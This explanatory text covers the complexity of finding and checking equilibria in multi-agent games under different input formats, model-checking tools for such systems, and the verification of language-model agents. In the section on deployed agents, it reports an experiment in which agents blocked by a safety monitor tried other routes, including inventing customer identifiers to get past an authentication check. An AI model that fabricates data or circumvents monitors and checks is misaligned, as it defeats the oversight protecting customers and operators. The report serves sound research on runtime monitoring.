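One agent, the chooser, sets each variable in order to true or false by moving to a state named after its choice. Each clause has an agent that never acts. Its goal is the set of states that make its clause true, so the first clause agent wins if play visits *x₁* or *x₂*. All three clause agents win if the chooser moves through *x₁*, *not x₂* and *x₃*, but the third loses if the chooser moves through *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃*.

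Suppose the chooser's goal holds from the start and W contains every agent. Then nobody has a reason to deviate, so a W-equilibrium exists exactly when some path visits all the goals, which happens exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Bouyer and colleagues also show that deciding whether such a game has any equilibrium is NP-hard. They add one extra agent, which plays heads or tails against each clause agent in turn before the chooser's first move. If the picks match, play stops and the clause agent wins. The extra agent wants play to reach the chooser, so it would switch away from any match, and no equilibrium stops early. But a clause agent that was going to lose later would switch to a match, so the only equilibria left are those in which every clause agent wins.

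In these games an agent may have only one action in a state, and the table has one row for each combination of actions available in that state. In the example, the chooser has two actions in five of the seven states and one in the other two, so the table has 12 rows. The table for a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses has only 200 rows, although the game has 201 agents.

Bouyer and colleagues show that the problem is in NP by using a run as the short proof, written as a finite beginning and a repeating cycle, each of polynomial length. An algorithm then solves the suspect game to check that no loser can profit by leaving the run. Each position in this game includes a set of suspects, and k agents have 2ᵏ such sets. However, an agent is a suspect only if it had more than one action available when the deviation occurred. A deviation with s suspects therefore requires a state with at least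 2ˢ rows in the transition table, so the suspect game stays polynomial in the size of the table.

### Why they kept the table

Bouyer and colleagues knew that their tables could be exponential in the number of agents, and remark that "there is no way to systematically avoid an explosion". Counting the possible tables shows why. The twenty-agent dock has 22 states and two actions per agent, so a table for a game of this size has 22 × 2^20 = 23,068,672 rows. Each row can name any of 22 next states, which gives 22^23,068,672 different tables. Any format therefore needs over 100 million bits for some of these games. A circuit for the dock is short because the dock is regular, unlike most games of its size.

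Another of their reasons was that, with tables, the complexity varies with the agents' goals. The problem is in P for Büchi goals and NP-complete for reachability and safety goals. When formulas replace the rows, as in the implicit structures that Laroussinie and colleagues studied for ATL, the problem is PSPACE-hard for all three kinds of goal, even though the input still lists every state.

The proof relies on the fact that agents see states but not actions. It starts from a statement of the form "for all x₁ there is an x₂ such that for all x₃ …, every clause is true". One agent is the defender, and each variable xₖ has two further agents, Aₖ and Bₖ. In the planned run, play goes straight to a state where the defender wins and everyone else loses. Any one of the other agents can divert play by changing its action and can then choose values for the "for all" variables, while the defender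 chooses the rest.

The transition formulas prevent a lone deviation by Aₖ from getting past the point where xₖ becomes false, and one by Bₖ from getting past the point where xₖ becomes true, so Bₖ is no longer a suspect once xₖ is true. At the end, the deviating agent challenges a clause, and the defender must name one of its literals. If the defender names xₖ, agent Bₖ decides whether the defender or the others win.

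The list of suspects records the values of the variables. If xₖ is true, Bₖ is innocent, so it follows its plan and lets the defender win. If xₖ is false, Bₖ may be the agent that deviated, and it would take the win for itself. The defender is therefore sure to win only if it names a true literal, so an equilibrium in which the defender wins exists exactly when the original statement is true.

The formulas in this proof depend on whether an odd or even number of agents choose a certain action, because any single agent can change that. A table would need a separate row for each combination of the agents' actions.

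### Circuits for the states as well

Rajasekaran and Vardi propose dropping the list of states too. In their *circuit-based model*, a state is an assignment of true or false to a set of variables, and so is each agent's action. One circuit computes the next state from the current state and the joint action, and each agent has another circuit that recognises its goal states. Only the agents are still listed one by one. Strategies are transducers whose memory is also a set of variables, with circuits that update the memory and choose the action.

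In the *explicit model* used for comparison, every agent has at least two actions in every state, and the transition table has a row for every state and joint action. Deciding whether a W-equilibrium exists is P-complete in the explicit model and EXPTIME-complete in the circuit-based one.

The proof of the lower bound with tables starts from a turn-based reachability game between a system, played by agent 1, and an environment, played by agent 2. In every state both agents name a next state, but only the choice of the agent who owns the current state counts. If agent 1 names a state that no edge leads to from the current one, play moves to a sink where agent 1 can never win. If agent 2 does so, play moves to a different sink, which belongs to agent 1's goal. Agent 2's goal is the empty set.

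Now let W be empty. Agent 2 always loses, so it cannot gain by deviating. A profile is therefore an equilibrium with no winners exactly when agent 2's strategy keeps agent 1 from its goal whatever agent 1 does. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the environment has a winning strategy. Applied to the earlier six-state graph with target t, the reduction gives a game with eight states, eight actions per agent and 512 rows. The equilibrium exists if play starts in s, where the environment can avoid t forever, but not if it starts in p, where the system can force play to t.

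The circuit version uses the same idea in a much larger game, whose states are the configurations of an alternating Turing machine with polynomial memory. Agent 1 makes the existential choices and wants the machine to accept, while agent 2 makes the universal choices. Each step affects only the cell under the head and the head's position, so a small circuit can compute it and detect illegal moves. An equilibrium without winners exists exactly when the machine does not accept. Deciding whether such a machine accepts is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a circuit-based game has such an equilibrium.

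The matching algorithm needs to be corrected because it can accept a run that is not an equilibrium outcome. Rajasekaran and Vardi compute a separate punishment for each possible deviator, but strategies in their model take only states as input, so agents cannot always tell who deviated. In the earlier example, agent 3 could not tell which of two agents had deviated.

The suspect game fixes this without changing either complexity class. With k agents there are at most 2ᵏ sets of suspects. In the explicit model the table has at least 2ᵏ rows, so the suspect game remains polynomial in size. In the circuit-based model, the numbers of states, joint actions and sets of suspects are each at most exponential, so the suspect game is at most exponential in size.

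### Exponents that add

For checking given strategies, Rajasekaran and Vardi obtain the same upper bound, PSPACE, whether the transducers are given as transition tables or as circuits. The bound is the same even though circuits add a second source of exponential growth. Writing out a circuit as a transition table can make a transducer exponentially larger, and combining the transducers of many agents can make the result exponentially larger again.

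If twenty agents each have a transducer with 30 bits of memory, each transducer has 2³⁰ memory states when written out as a transition table. Together they have (2³⁰)²⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰ joint memory states, but storing one takes only 600 bits. The exponents add because a joint memory state contains one state from each transducer. In LTL synthesis the exponentials are nested instead, because making an automaton deterministic produces states that are sets of the old automaton's states.

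The lower bound for circuits uses only one agent. The state of the game is a snapshot of a machine with polynomial memory. The agent's transducer copies the snapshot into its own memory and outputs the machine's next step, which the transition circuit carries out. The agent wins if the machine accepts. There is no interaction between agents, and Rajasekaran and Vardi say that the circuits seem to be the main source of hardness here. For tables, they prove PSPACE-hardness only in turn-based games, with one agent for each tape cell.

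### Does NP-completeness mix two models?

Rajasekaran and Vardi object to what they call a *model gap*, in which a paper proves an upper bound for general games with simultaneous moves but a lower bound only for a restricted kind of game with a small transition table. They say that combining the two bounds leads to "incorrect completeness statements", and their main example is the 2015 theorem.

The objection is right under their own rule. If every agent has two actions in every state, a table with n rows has at most log₂ n agents, so a million rows allow at most 19. The game for the formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses would need 101 × 2²⁰¹ rows, about 3 × 10⁶², so nobody could construct its table in polynomial time.

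But the 2015 paper does not have that rule. Its definition requires only that each agent have at least one action in each state, and its formula for the size of the table multiplies the numbers of available actions. So a turn-based game is an ordinary input with a small table. The theorem is correct because the NP algorithm covers every game in this format and the hardness proof produces games in the same format. Rajasekaran and Vardi's result is also correct, but it concerns a different input format.

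The difference comes from the step that finds a run visiting every winner's goal. The algorithm must track which winners' goals the run has not yet visited, and there are 2^|W| possibilities, where |W| is the number of winners. The other steps take time polynomial in the size of the table in both formats. If all agents have two actions in every state, 2^|W| is never larger than the number of rows, so the whole search is polynomial. If agents may have a single action, a table with 200 rows can include 200 clause agents, and 2²⁰⁰ is far larger than the number of rows. For ten winners, though, the factor is only 1,024 in either format.

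So the rule makes the problem easier mainly by making the input longer. Adding an agent whose two actions have no effect doubles the size of the table without adding anything to the game. Satisfiability would also be in P if every formula with v variables had to be followed by 2ᵛ blank spaces, because trying every assignment would then take time polynomial in the length of the input.

Rajasekaran and Vardi justify the rule by saying that it gives each agent a meaningful choice, a reasonable goal that does not require two actions in *every* state. One could add a state for each clause agent before the chooser's first move, in which that agent alone decides whether to go left or right. This takes only a few rows per agent, gives every agent a real choice somewhere, and leaves the problem NP-hard. The rule also does not guarantee influence, because in the explicit model's P-hardness proof each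 agent's action is ignored whenever the other agent owns the state.

### Checking needs little memory when the table is large

For checking, the two-action rule implies that no reduction with a logarithmic number of agents can prove PSPACE-hardness for Rajasekaran and Vardi's explicit model if the reduction uses only logarithmic memory, as standard reductions do. Rajasekaran and Vardi do not draw this conclusion. They regard the lack of a PSPACE-hardness proof for the model as a gap in the literature, and suggest that a reduction with a logarithmic number of agents would be ideal but would need a new technique.

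Let n be the length of the input. There are at most log₂ n agents, and each transducer has at most n memory states, which take log₂ n bits, so a joint memory state takes about (log n)² bits. With a million rows, 19 agents and a million memory states per agent, it takes 380 bits. Wehar (2025) describes the same calculation in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* for the related problem of finding a word that k automata all accept. A nondeterministic search for such a word needs memory of order k·log n, which is (log n)² when k = log n. Savitch's method makes the search deterministic and at most squares the memory, which gives (log n)⁴.

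Suppose every problem in PSPACE had a logarithmic-memory reduction to checking in the explicit model. An input of length m would become a game of length at most mᶜ for some constant c. The logarithm of mᶜ is only c·log m, so the checker would need memory of order (log m)⁴. Each problem in PSPACE would then have an algorithm that uses only that much memory, because it could recompute parts of the game as needed instead of storing it. The space hierarchy theorem, the counterpart for memory of the time hierarchy theorem, rules this out because it implies that some problems solvable with m bits of memory are not solvable with (log m)⁴.

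Polynomial-time reductions are harder to rule out, because P might equal PSPACE. But the checker can visit all the combinations in time n^(O(log n)), so such a reduction would give every problem in PSPACE a quasipolynomial algorithm, which few complexity theorists would expect.

The attempt with logarithmically many agents fails for a related reason. Rajasekaran and Vardi note that log n agents sharing a tape of n cells would have to remember n/log n cells each, which takes too many memory states. A shorter tape avoids this problem. Wehar divides a tape of k·log n cells into k blocks and assigns one automaton to each. A block of log n bits has only n possible contents, so the automata stay small. Similarly, log n agents can store a tape of (log n)² cells, while the state of the game records the head's position and the machine's internal state. Each agent needs only two actions, to report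 the bit under the head, so the table stays polynomial in size. Checking in the explicit model can therefore be used to simulate any machine with about (log n)² bits of memory, so the estimate above must be close.

When single actions are allowed, the turn-based proof applies and checking is PSPACE-complete. By the space hierarchy theorem, checking therefore needs more memory than any fixed power of log n. So the two table formats provably differ for checking, while for finding an equilibrium the difference depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

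| Format of the game | Does an equilibrium with given winners exist? | Do given strategies form one? |
|---|---|---|
| Table, at least two actions for every agent in every state | P-complete | solvable with (log n)⁴ bits of memory, so not PSPACE-hard under logarithmic-memory reductions |
| Table, single actions allowed | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Listed states, formulas for the transitions | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | PSPACE-complete |
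| Circuits | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The strategies are explicit transducers in the first three rows and circuits in the last. The entries in the third row follow from those in the neighbouring rows, except for the PSPACE-hardness of finding an equilibrium. A transition table can be rewritten as formulas without becoming much larger, and formulas are a special kind of circuit.

When the system is given as transition tables, finding an equilibrium appears to be easier than checking given strategies, because it is enough to search for simple strategies. With circuits, checking appears to be easier, because it doesn't require working out how to punish agents that deviate.

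### Idle agents, and which format to use

Rajasekaran and Vardi are dissatisfied with their P-hardness proof for tables because it has only two agents. They argue that a proof about multi-agent systems should produce games whose number of agents grows with the input. For circuits, they achieve this by adding idle agents, each of which makes the circuit only slightly larger. They consider finding such a proof for tables a major open issue, and say that the number of agents could be at most polylogarithmic in the input size.

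The same padding already works for tables. Adding log₂ n idle agents, each with an empty goal and two actions that the transition function ignores, makes the table 2^(log₂ n) = n times as long. The longer table is still polynomial in size, and writing it out requires little more than a counter. The idle agents lose whatever they do, so the equilibria without winners are essentially the same as before. In the six-state example, three idle agents increase the table from 512 rows to 4,096. Padding can add only O(log n) agents, because with (log n)² agents the table would have at least n^(log n) rows, which is more than polynomial.

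This kind of padding does little beyond meeting the formal requirement, in either format. An idle agent has no effect on the game, so adding a thousand of them to a proof reveals nothing more about interaction. The NP-hardness proof with one chooser and 200 clause agents is more informative about what many interacting agents add, even though the clause agents never act, because the difficulty comes from satisfying many agents at once and disappears when there are few.

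Rajasekaran and Vardi's other argument for circuits is stronger. They argue that nobody writes software as a table of all joint actions. Designers write short programs, so complexity results about circuits apply to what they write. But circuits can obscure how much of a problem's complexity comes from strategic interaction, which the theory was meant to isolate. Rajasekaran and Vardi avoid temporal goals for this reason, but a compact description of the state space can obscure it just as well, as their PSPACE-hardness proof with a single agent shows.

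## What software tools can check, and how far this reaches AI agents, 2017 to 2026

Most tools for checking multi-agent systems take short programs as input instead of transition tables, so in the worst case their running time grows at least exponentially with the length of the input. How soon this growth appears in practice depends on how regular the system is and which step of the algorithm takes longest.

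### Storing sets of states as diagrams

MCMAS is a model checker for ATL and for statements about what agents know. Its input language, ISPL, describes each agent separately. According to *Logic Column 19* (2007), the user lists each agent's local states and actions, a protocol for choosing among the actions, and rules for how the local state changes after each joint action.

MCMAS stores a set of combined states as a *binary decision diagram* (BDD) instead of listing them one by one. A BDD is a flow chart that tests one true-or-false variable at a time and ends in "yes" or "no", with identical parts drawn only once. At the twenty-agent dock, a BDD for "the agents clash" can test in turn whether each agent goes. It only has to track whether nobody or exactly one agent has gone so far, because a second one leads straight to "yes". As a result, 38 tests cover all 1,048,576 joint actions. The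 backward search for ATL works on whole diagrams, so a single operation can process millions of states.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) stays small only if its later tests depend on little information about the earlier variables. Suppose a diagram represents whether two robots are in the same place, and each position has 20 bits. If it tests the first bit of both positions, then the second bit of both, and so on, it needs 62 nodes. If it tests the whole first position before the second, it needs a separate branch for every possible first position, which takes over three million nodes. For some functions, such as the middle bit of a product, every order of the variables gives an exponentially large diagram.

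This makes running times hard to predict. *Petri Net Based Symbolic Model Checking for Computation Tree Logic of Knowledge* (2020) tested MCMAS on the dining cryptographers, a protocol that lets a group find out whether one of its members paid for dinner without revealing who. MCMAS finished within five hours for 32 and for 36 cryptographers, but gave no result after twelve hours for 30 and for 34. A worse variable order for 30 and 34 could explain this.

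Sometimes a theorem lets a tool check a small system instead of a large one. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) reports that MCMAS could not build a model of 90 robots within an hour. A variant, MCMAS-P, checked two robots in under 0.1 seconds, and for this kind of system the result holds for any number of robots.

### When the formula is the bottleneck

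ATL*AS, a 2025 model checker for ATL*, reads a version of ISPL and checks whether a coalition can force a temporal objective. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli tested it on a system in which agents move a counter and a coalition tries to bring it to its maximum. The version of the tool that lists states took over 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while the version that uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs) handled more than three million in under an hour and a half.

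The objective in that test was a single "eventually". In a second test, the model had only about a thousand states, but the formula contained up to twenty nested "eventually" conditions. The running time rose linearly up to 11 conditions and exponentially from 12. From 19 conditions on, all three programs that ATL*AS uses to translate formulas into automata ran out of resources. This fits the theory, in which the double exponential comes from the formula, not the model.

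Both tests concern runs that end after a fixed number of steps. Infinite runs need more complicated automata, and checking them often took several orders of magnitude longer. Even on infinite runs, ATL*AS was much faster than MCMAS-SL[1G], an older tool for a slightly more general logic. On a 257-state model of six processes sharing a resource, ATL*AS took 21 seconds and MCMAS-SL[1G] took almost 17 hours. Model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete for both logics, so this difference does not show up in the complexity class.

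The most realistic test was a network of five servers with one attacker and two automated defenders that share a budget. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli looked for the smallest budget that lets the defenders keep the attacker out after ten steps. It ranged from 10 to 14 units, depending on how the defenders turn warning signs into a level of suspicion. Some versions of the model had over a million states, and the tool checked them in under an hour.

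These budgets guarantee less than they seem to. Real defenders cannot see everything the attacker does, but the checker allows strategies that rely on full information. To compensate, the model makes the available actions depend on the level of suspicion, but a strategy could still use hidden facts to choose among those actions, such as which server to inspect first. The objective, "eventually always not compromised", is also weak, because on a run of ten steps it requires only that the server be clean at the last step. An attacker could copy confidential data in step 3 and lose access in step 9 without violating it.

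### Tools for equilibria

In 2017, Gao and colleagues described how to do rational verification with MCMAS, whose extension for strategy logic can express that a strategy profile is an equilibrium. A dedicated tool, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), followed in 2018. It takes as input a system written in reactive modules, an LTL goal for each agent and an LTL property. It solves Non-Emptiness, E-Nash and A-Nash, and can construct the agents' strategies.

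*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* compares EVE with MCMAS and with PRALINE, a tool that uses the suspect game to handle Büchi goals. One benchmark is a gossip protocol in which servers alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates, and each server's goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. The table gives the seconds each tool needed to decide whether an equilibrium exists, with a two-hour limit.

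| Servers | States | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 761 |
| 6 | 64 | 17 | 255 | no result |
| 7 | 128 | 203 | 5,156 | no result |
| 8 | 256 | 4,697 | no result | no result |

E-Nash was harder for EVE, which took 634 seconds with six servers and exceeded the limit with seven. These results are old and come from a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory, but newer hardware alone would not help much. Adding the eighth server made Non-Emptiness 23 times slower, so a computer 23 times as fast could handle about one more server.

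EVE spends most of its time translating the goals and the program into a parity game, and solving that game is comparatively quick. In another benchmark, two robots cross a grid and must never occupy the same square. Going from a 4 × 4 to a 5 × 5 grid raised the average time for E-Nash from 1.6 to 22.5 seconds, because each coordinate then needs a third bit and the formula compares positions bit by bit. The polynomial-time algorithm for parity games from November 2026 affects only the solving step, so it would do little for EVE on such inputs.

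The tools can also give different answers for the same game. In one five-state game with three agents, EVE finds an equilibrium, while PRALINE and MCMAS find none. Each answer is correct under that tool's definition of a strategy. EVE lets strategies depend on the agents' past actions, so the other agents can tell who deviated. Strategies in PRALINE and MCMAS depend only on states. In a twelve-state game, EVE and PRALINE find an equilibrium, but MCMAS does not because it allows only strategies without memory. To interpret a result of "no equilibrium", a reader has to know which strategies the tool considered.

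EVE looks for equilibria without taking the agents' strategies as input. Another tool, EAGLE, takes a strategy profile and checks whether it is an equilibrium when the agents' goals are formulas of CTL, a temporal logic for branching runs.

PRISM-games covers systems in which chance decides some moves. It takes guarded commands with probabilities as input and computes the probability or expected reward that a coalition can secure. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes its methods for simultaneous moves, including the search for equilibria. For games without a time limit, the tool repeatedly solves a one-shot game in each state, using the previous round's values as payoffs, so its results are approximations. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends the search for equilibria to more than two players.

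### What researchers verify about language-model agents

All of these tools start from a program that fully describes what each agent can do. An agent built on a language model chooses its actions by generating text, and research on verifying such agents has mostly used other methods. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour for these agents. Thirteen rely on temporal logic. Only two verify multi-agent systems, and neither uses ATL, ATL* or an equilibrium concept. One checks a language model's assignment of tasks to factory robots, and the other, AgentVerify, places a language model inside a finite-state machine. Both combine the whole system into a single automaton, so no agent is modelled with its own strategies or goals.

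The other systems in the survey mostly concern a single agent:

- AgentProof checks the graph of an agent's workflow before the agent runs. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% violated a policy that requires human approval.
- AgentSpec checks each action against rules just before the agent carries it out, which takes milliseconds per rule. It stopped over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents.
- Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, such as "authenticate before reading data", while the model is still generating its next step.

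When three of the survey's authors repeated its search in September 2026, they found eleven relevant studies that were not among its original 38. One of them, which appeared after the first search, is about translating English into strategic logic.

### A language model guesses and a checker verifies

Language models can also help with the checking itself. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, use one to propose strategies in *natural ATL* (NatATL), a version of ATL in which a coalition may use only simple strategies. Each strategy is an ordered list of rules, for example:

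1. If the battery is low, go to the charger.
2. If the path is clear, move forward.
3. Otherwise, wait.

The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. The problem is to decide whether some strategy whose conditions have total size at most k guarantees the objective.

Existing tools work by generating all the candidates. With five basic propositions, three logical connectives and three actions, the paper's upper bound on the number of candidates is about 3.6 billion for k = 3 and about 9 × 10²⁴ for k = 5. Checking a single candidate is much easier, because the checker removes the coalition's other actions from the model and runs ordinary model checking on what remains.

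In the new method, the language model Qwen3-32B reads the game, the objective and the bound, and proposes a list of rules. The model checker VITAMIN then tests the proposal. If the proposal fails but an ATL check shows that some strategy exists, possibly a more complicated one, the language model gets an explanation and a second attempt. If the ATL check finds no strategy of any size, there is no simple one either.

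Having a language model propose solutions and a checker test them suits the theory for the same reason that Sudoku illustrates NP. A solution can be checked regardless of how it was found. A bad guess by the language model wastes time but cannot cause a false "yes", provided that the checker is correct and the formal model describes the right system.

A "no" is less reliable, because a winning strategy may still exist when the language model fails to find one. The same limit would apply to A-Nash. A language model could refute "every equilibrium is safe" by proposing an unsafe equilibrium, but failing to find one would not prove the statement. Proposing whole strategy profiles would also help less when each agent has its own transducer, because checking such a profile can be PSPACE-complete.

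Aruta and colleagues built a dataset of 4,211 games with objectives, starting from examples written by experts and varying them automatically. On the 1,411 cases they evaluated, the method reached 92% accuracy. In 41 cases the checker rejected the final proposal, and in 72 the language model proposed nothing although the ATL check was positive. Some of those 72 may not be mistakes, since ATL allows strategies larger than the bound. But the accuracy figure excludes 51 cases in which the language model's output was cut off, and counting them as failures lowers it to about 89%.

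NatSTV, an older tool that tries all strategies, took about 313 seconds for 12 states and ran out of time at 14. The new method, in which a language model guesses a strategy, took about 200 seconds for 50 states, a coalition of eleven agents and k = 100. Fifty states is still a small system, and for six states the language model took over a minute while NatSTV took under a second. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to NatSTV, because an exhaustive search can establish that no strategy exists, and a larger k makes that search harder but only gives the language model more acceptable answers.

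### Translating English into ATL

Somebody has to write a requirement as a formula before a tool can check it. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested whether language models can do this. Two experts wrote 1,100 English requirements, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and translated them into ATL or ATL*.

One requirement for the dock, "Both agents can ensure that the dock serves somebody", is ambiguous. It may mean that each agent can ensure this alone, or that they can do so together. The first reading is false, because an agent that goes may cause a clash, and if it waits, the other may wait too. The second is true, because the agents can agree on who goes. In the dataset, a translation of such a sentence is correct only if it gives both readings.

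The table shows accuracy on 218 test sentences. Every prompt included a few worked examples, and the last column is for models that also had further training on the dataset.

| Model | Without further training | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | not tested |
| Qwen-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 46% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion | 42% | 82% |
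| Qwen, 3 billion | 37% | 80% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 35% | 77% |

A small model that runs on a company's own computers can therefore match a much larger commercial one, which helps when the requirements are confidential. The figures are estimates, because another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the answers that did not exactly match the experts' formulas. Such answers can still be correct, for instance if they only name the propositions differently. Llama's judgments matched those of human experts on 82% of the cases the experts reviewed. GPT-5.4 was a much worse judge, mostly because it rejected formulas that differed only in naming.

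Even the best systems get about one requirement in seven wrong, and no checker catches these mistakes. VITAMIN can reject a formula with faulty syntax, but it accepts a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning and then correctly proves a property the user didn't intend. Dantas and colleagues report a larger gap between valid syntax and correct meaning for PDDL, a language for planning problems. In one benchmark, 96% of GPT-4o's translations were syntactically valid, but only 25% were correct. A person who knows the system still has to read the formula, and the server example shows that experts' formulas need checking too.

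### From the model to the deployed agent

Even a correct proof about a correct formula applies only to a finite model, and nobody can supply a language-model agent as a finite model small enough to check. The agent's memory is the text in its context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so the agent has finitely many states in principle but far too many for any tool. Its goals come from training and English instructions rather than a formula. Its strategy may also change whenever the provider updates the language model.

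The agent may not play an equilibrium either. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested agents based on two language models in auctions where bidding one's true valuation is a dominant strategy. In the simplest auction of this kind, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent that values an item at 10 gains nothing by bidding 9, and if somebody else bids 9.50, it loses an item it could have bought for 9.50. One language model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, though it usually came close. These deviations did no harm, since the item still went to the right bidder every time, but they show that a language model may not play a strategy even when it has an incentive to.

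One response is to model less of the system. AgentVerify treats the language model as a component that may output anything and checks the ordinary program around it. A property that holds on this assumption holds whatever the language model's goals and memory, just as a true coalition statement holds whatever the other agents want. In both cases, many useful properties fail because the language model or the other agents could in principle do something absurd.

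Abstraction can also shrink the rest of the system. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) presents a method that removes variables from the agents' programs without building the full state space, and *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) extends it to systems with clocks. Suppose a designer removes a robot's battery level in a way that lets the simplified robot keep driving on an empty battery. If the simplified robot never causes a collision, neither does the real one, but a collision it does cause may be impossible in reality.

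This reasoning does not carry over directly to equilibria. To be safe, an abstraction should give a deviating agent at least the options it really has, and give the agents that punish it no more than they really have. But the same agent may deviate in one case and punish in another, so neither adding nor removing options is always safe.

Another approach is to check agents while they run. Albayaydh and Zhao placed a program between negotiating agents to check every message against the protocol's rules before passing it on. The program made outcomes less variable for both language models. With a structured protocol, all negotiations succeeded, compared with about 97% and 93% in free conversation, a difference of one or two negotiations in thirty. Another task, dividing goods fairly among three agents, succeeded in only 4% of trials. Such checks also cannot detect an untruthful bid, because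 a false valuation is still a valid message.

Blocking bad actions may not be enough to get a task done safely. In an experiment by Dantas and colleagues on customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one route, they tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past an authentication check. This single experiment used two fairly small language models, so the figures may not hold for stronger ones. Agent-C avoids the problem in part by steering the model towards a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 84% to 100% and task performance from 66% to 71%.

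A model can also come from observation. ProbGuard, another system in the survey, records an agent's behaviour and estimates the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms. These probability estimates always contain errors. Berthon and colleagues address this problem with strategies that still work if the true probabilities differ somewhat from the estimates.

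In their example, two companies either treat their wastewater or discharge it into a river. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its water, the quality rises or falls with probability 0.5 each. If both treat it, the quality is certain to rise. By treating its own water, one company can guarantee an improvement in the next step with probability at least 0.5. If the estimated probabilities may be off by 0.1, it can guarantee only 0.4. A requirement of at least 0.45 therefore holds in the estimated model but not robustly.

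Small errors also add up over time. If the estimated chance of an accident is 0.1% per round but the true chance is 0.2%, the probability of at least one accident in 1,000 rounds is 86%, not the estimated 63%.

Berthon and colleagues consider errors in individual probabilities and errors that depend on shared parameters, such as a weather forecast that affects many transitions at once. Their results are theoretical, and they think it is too early to implement such methods for multi-agent systems. The tolerance covers only errors in the probabilities, so it does not account for an action that the real agent can take but the model omits.
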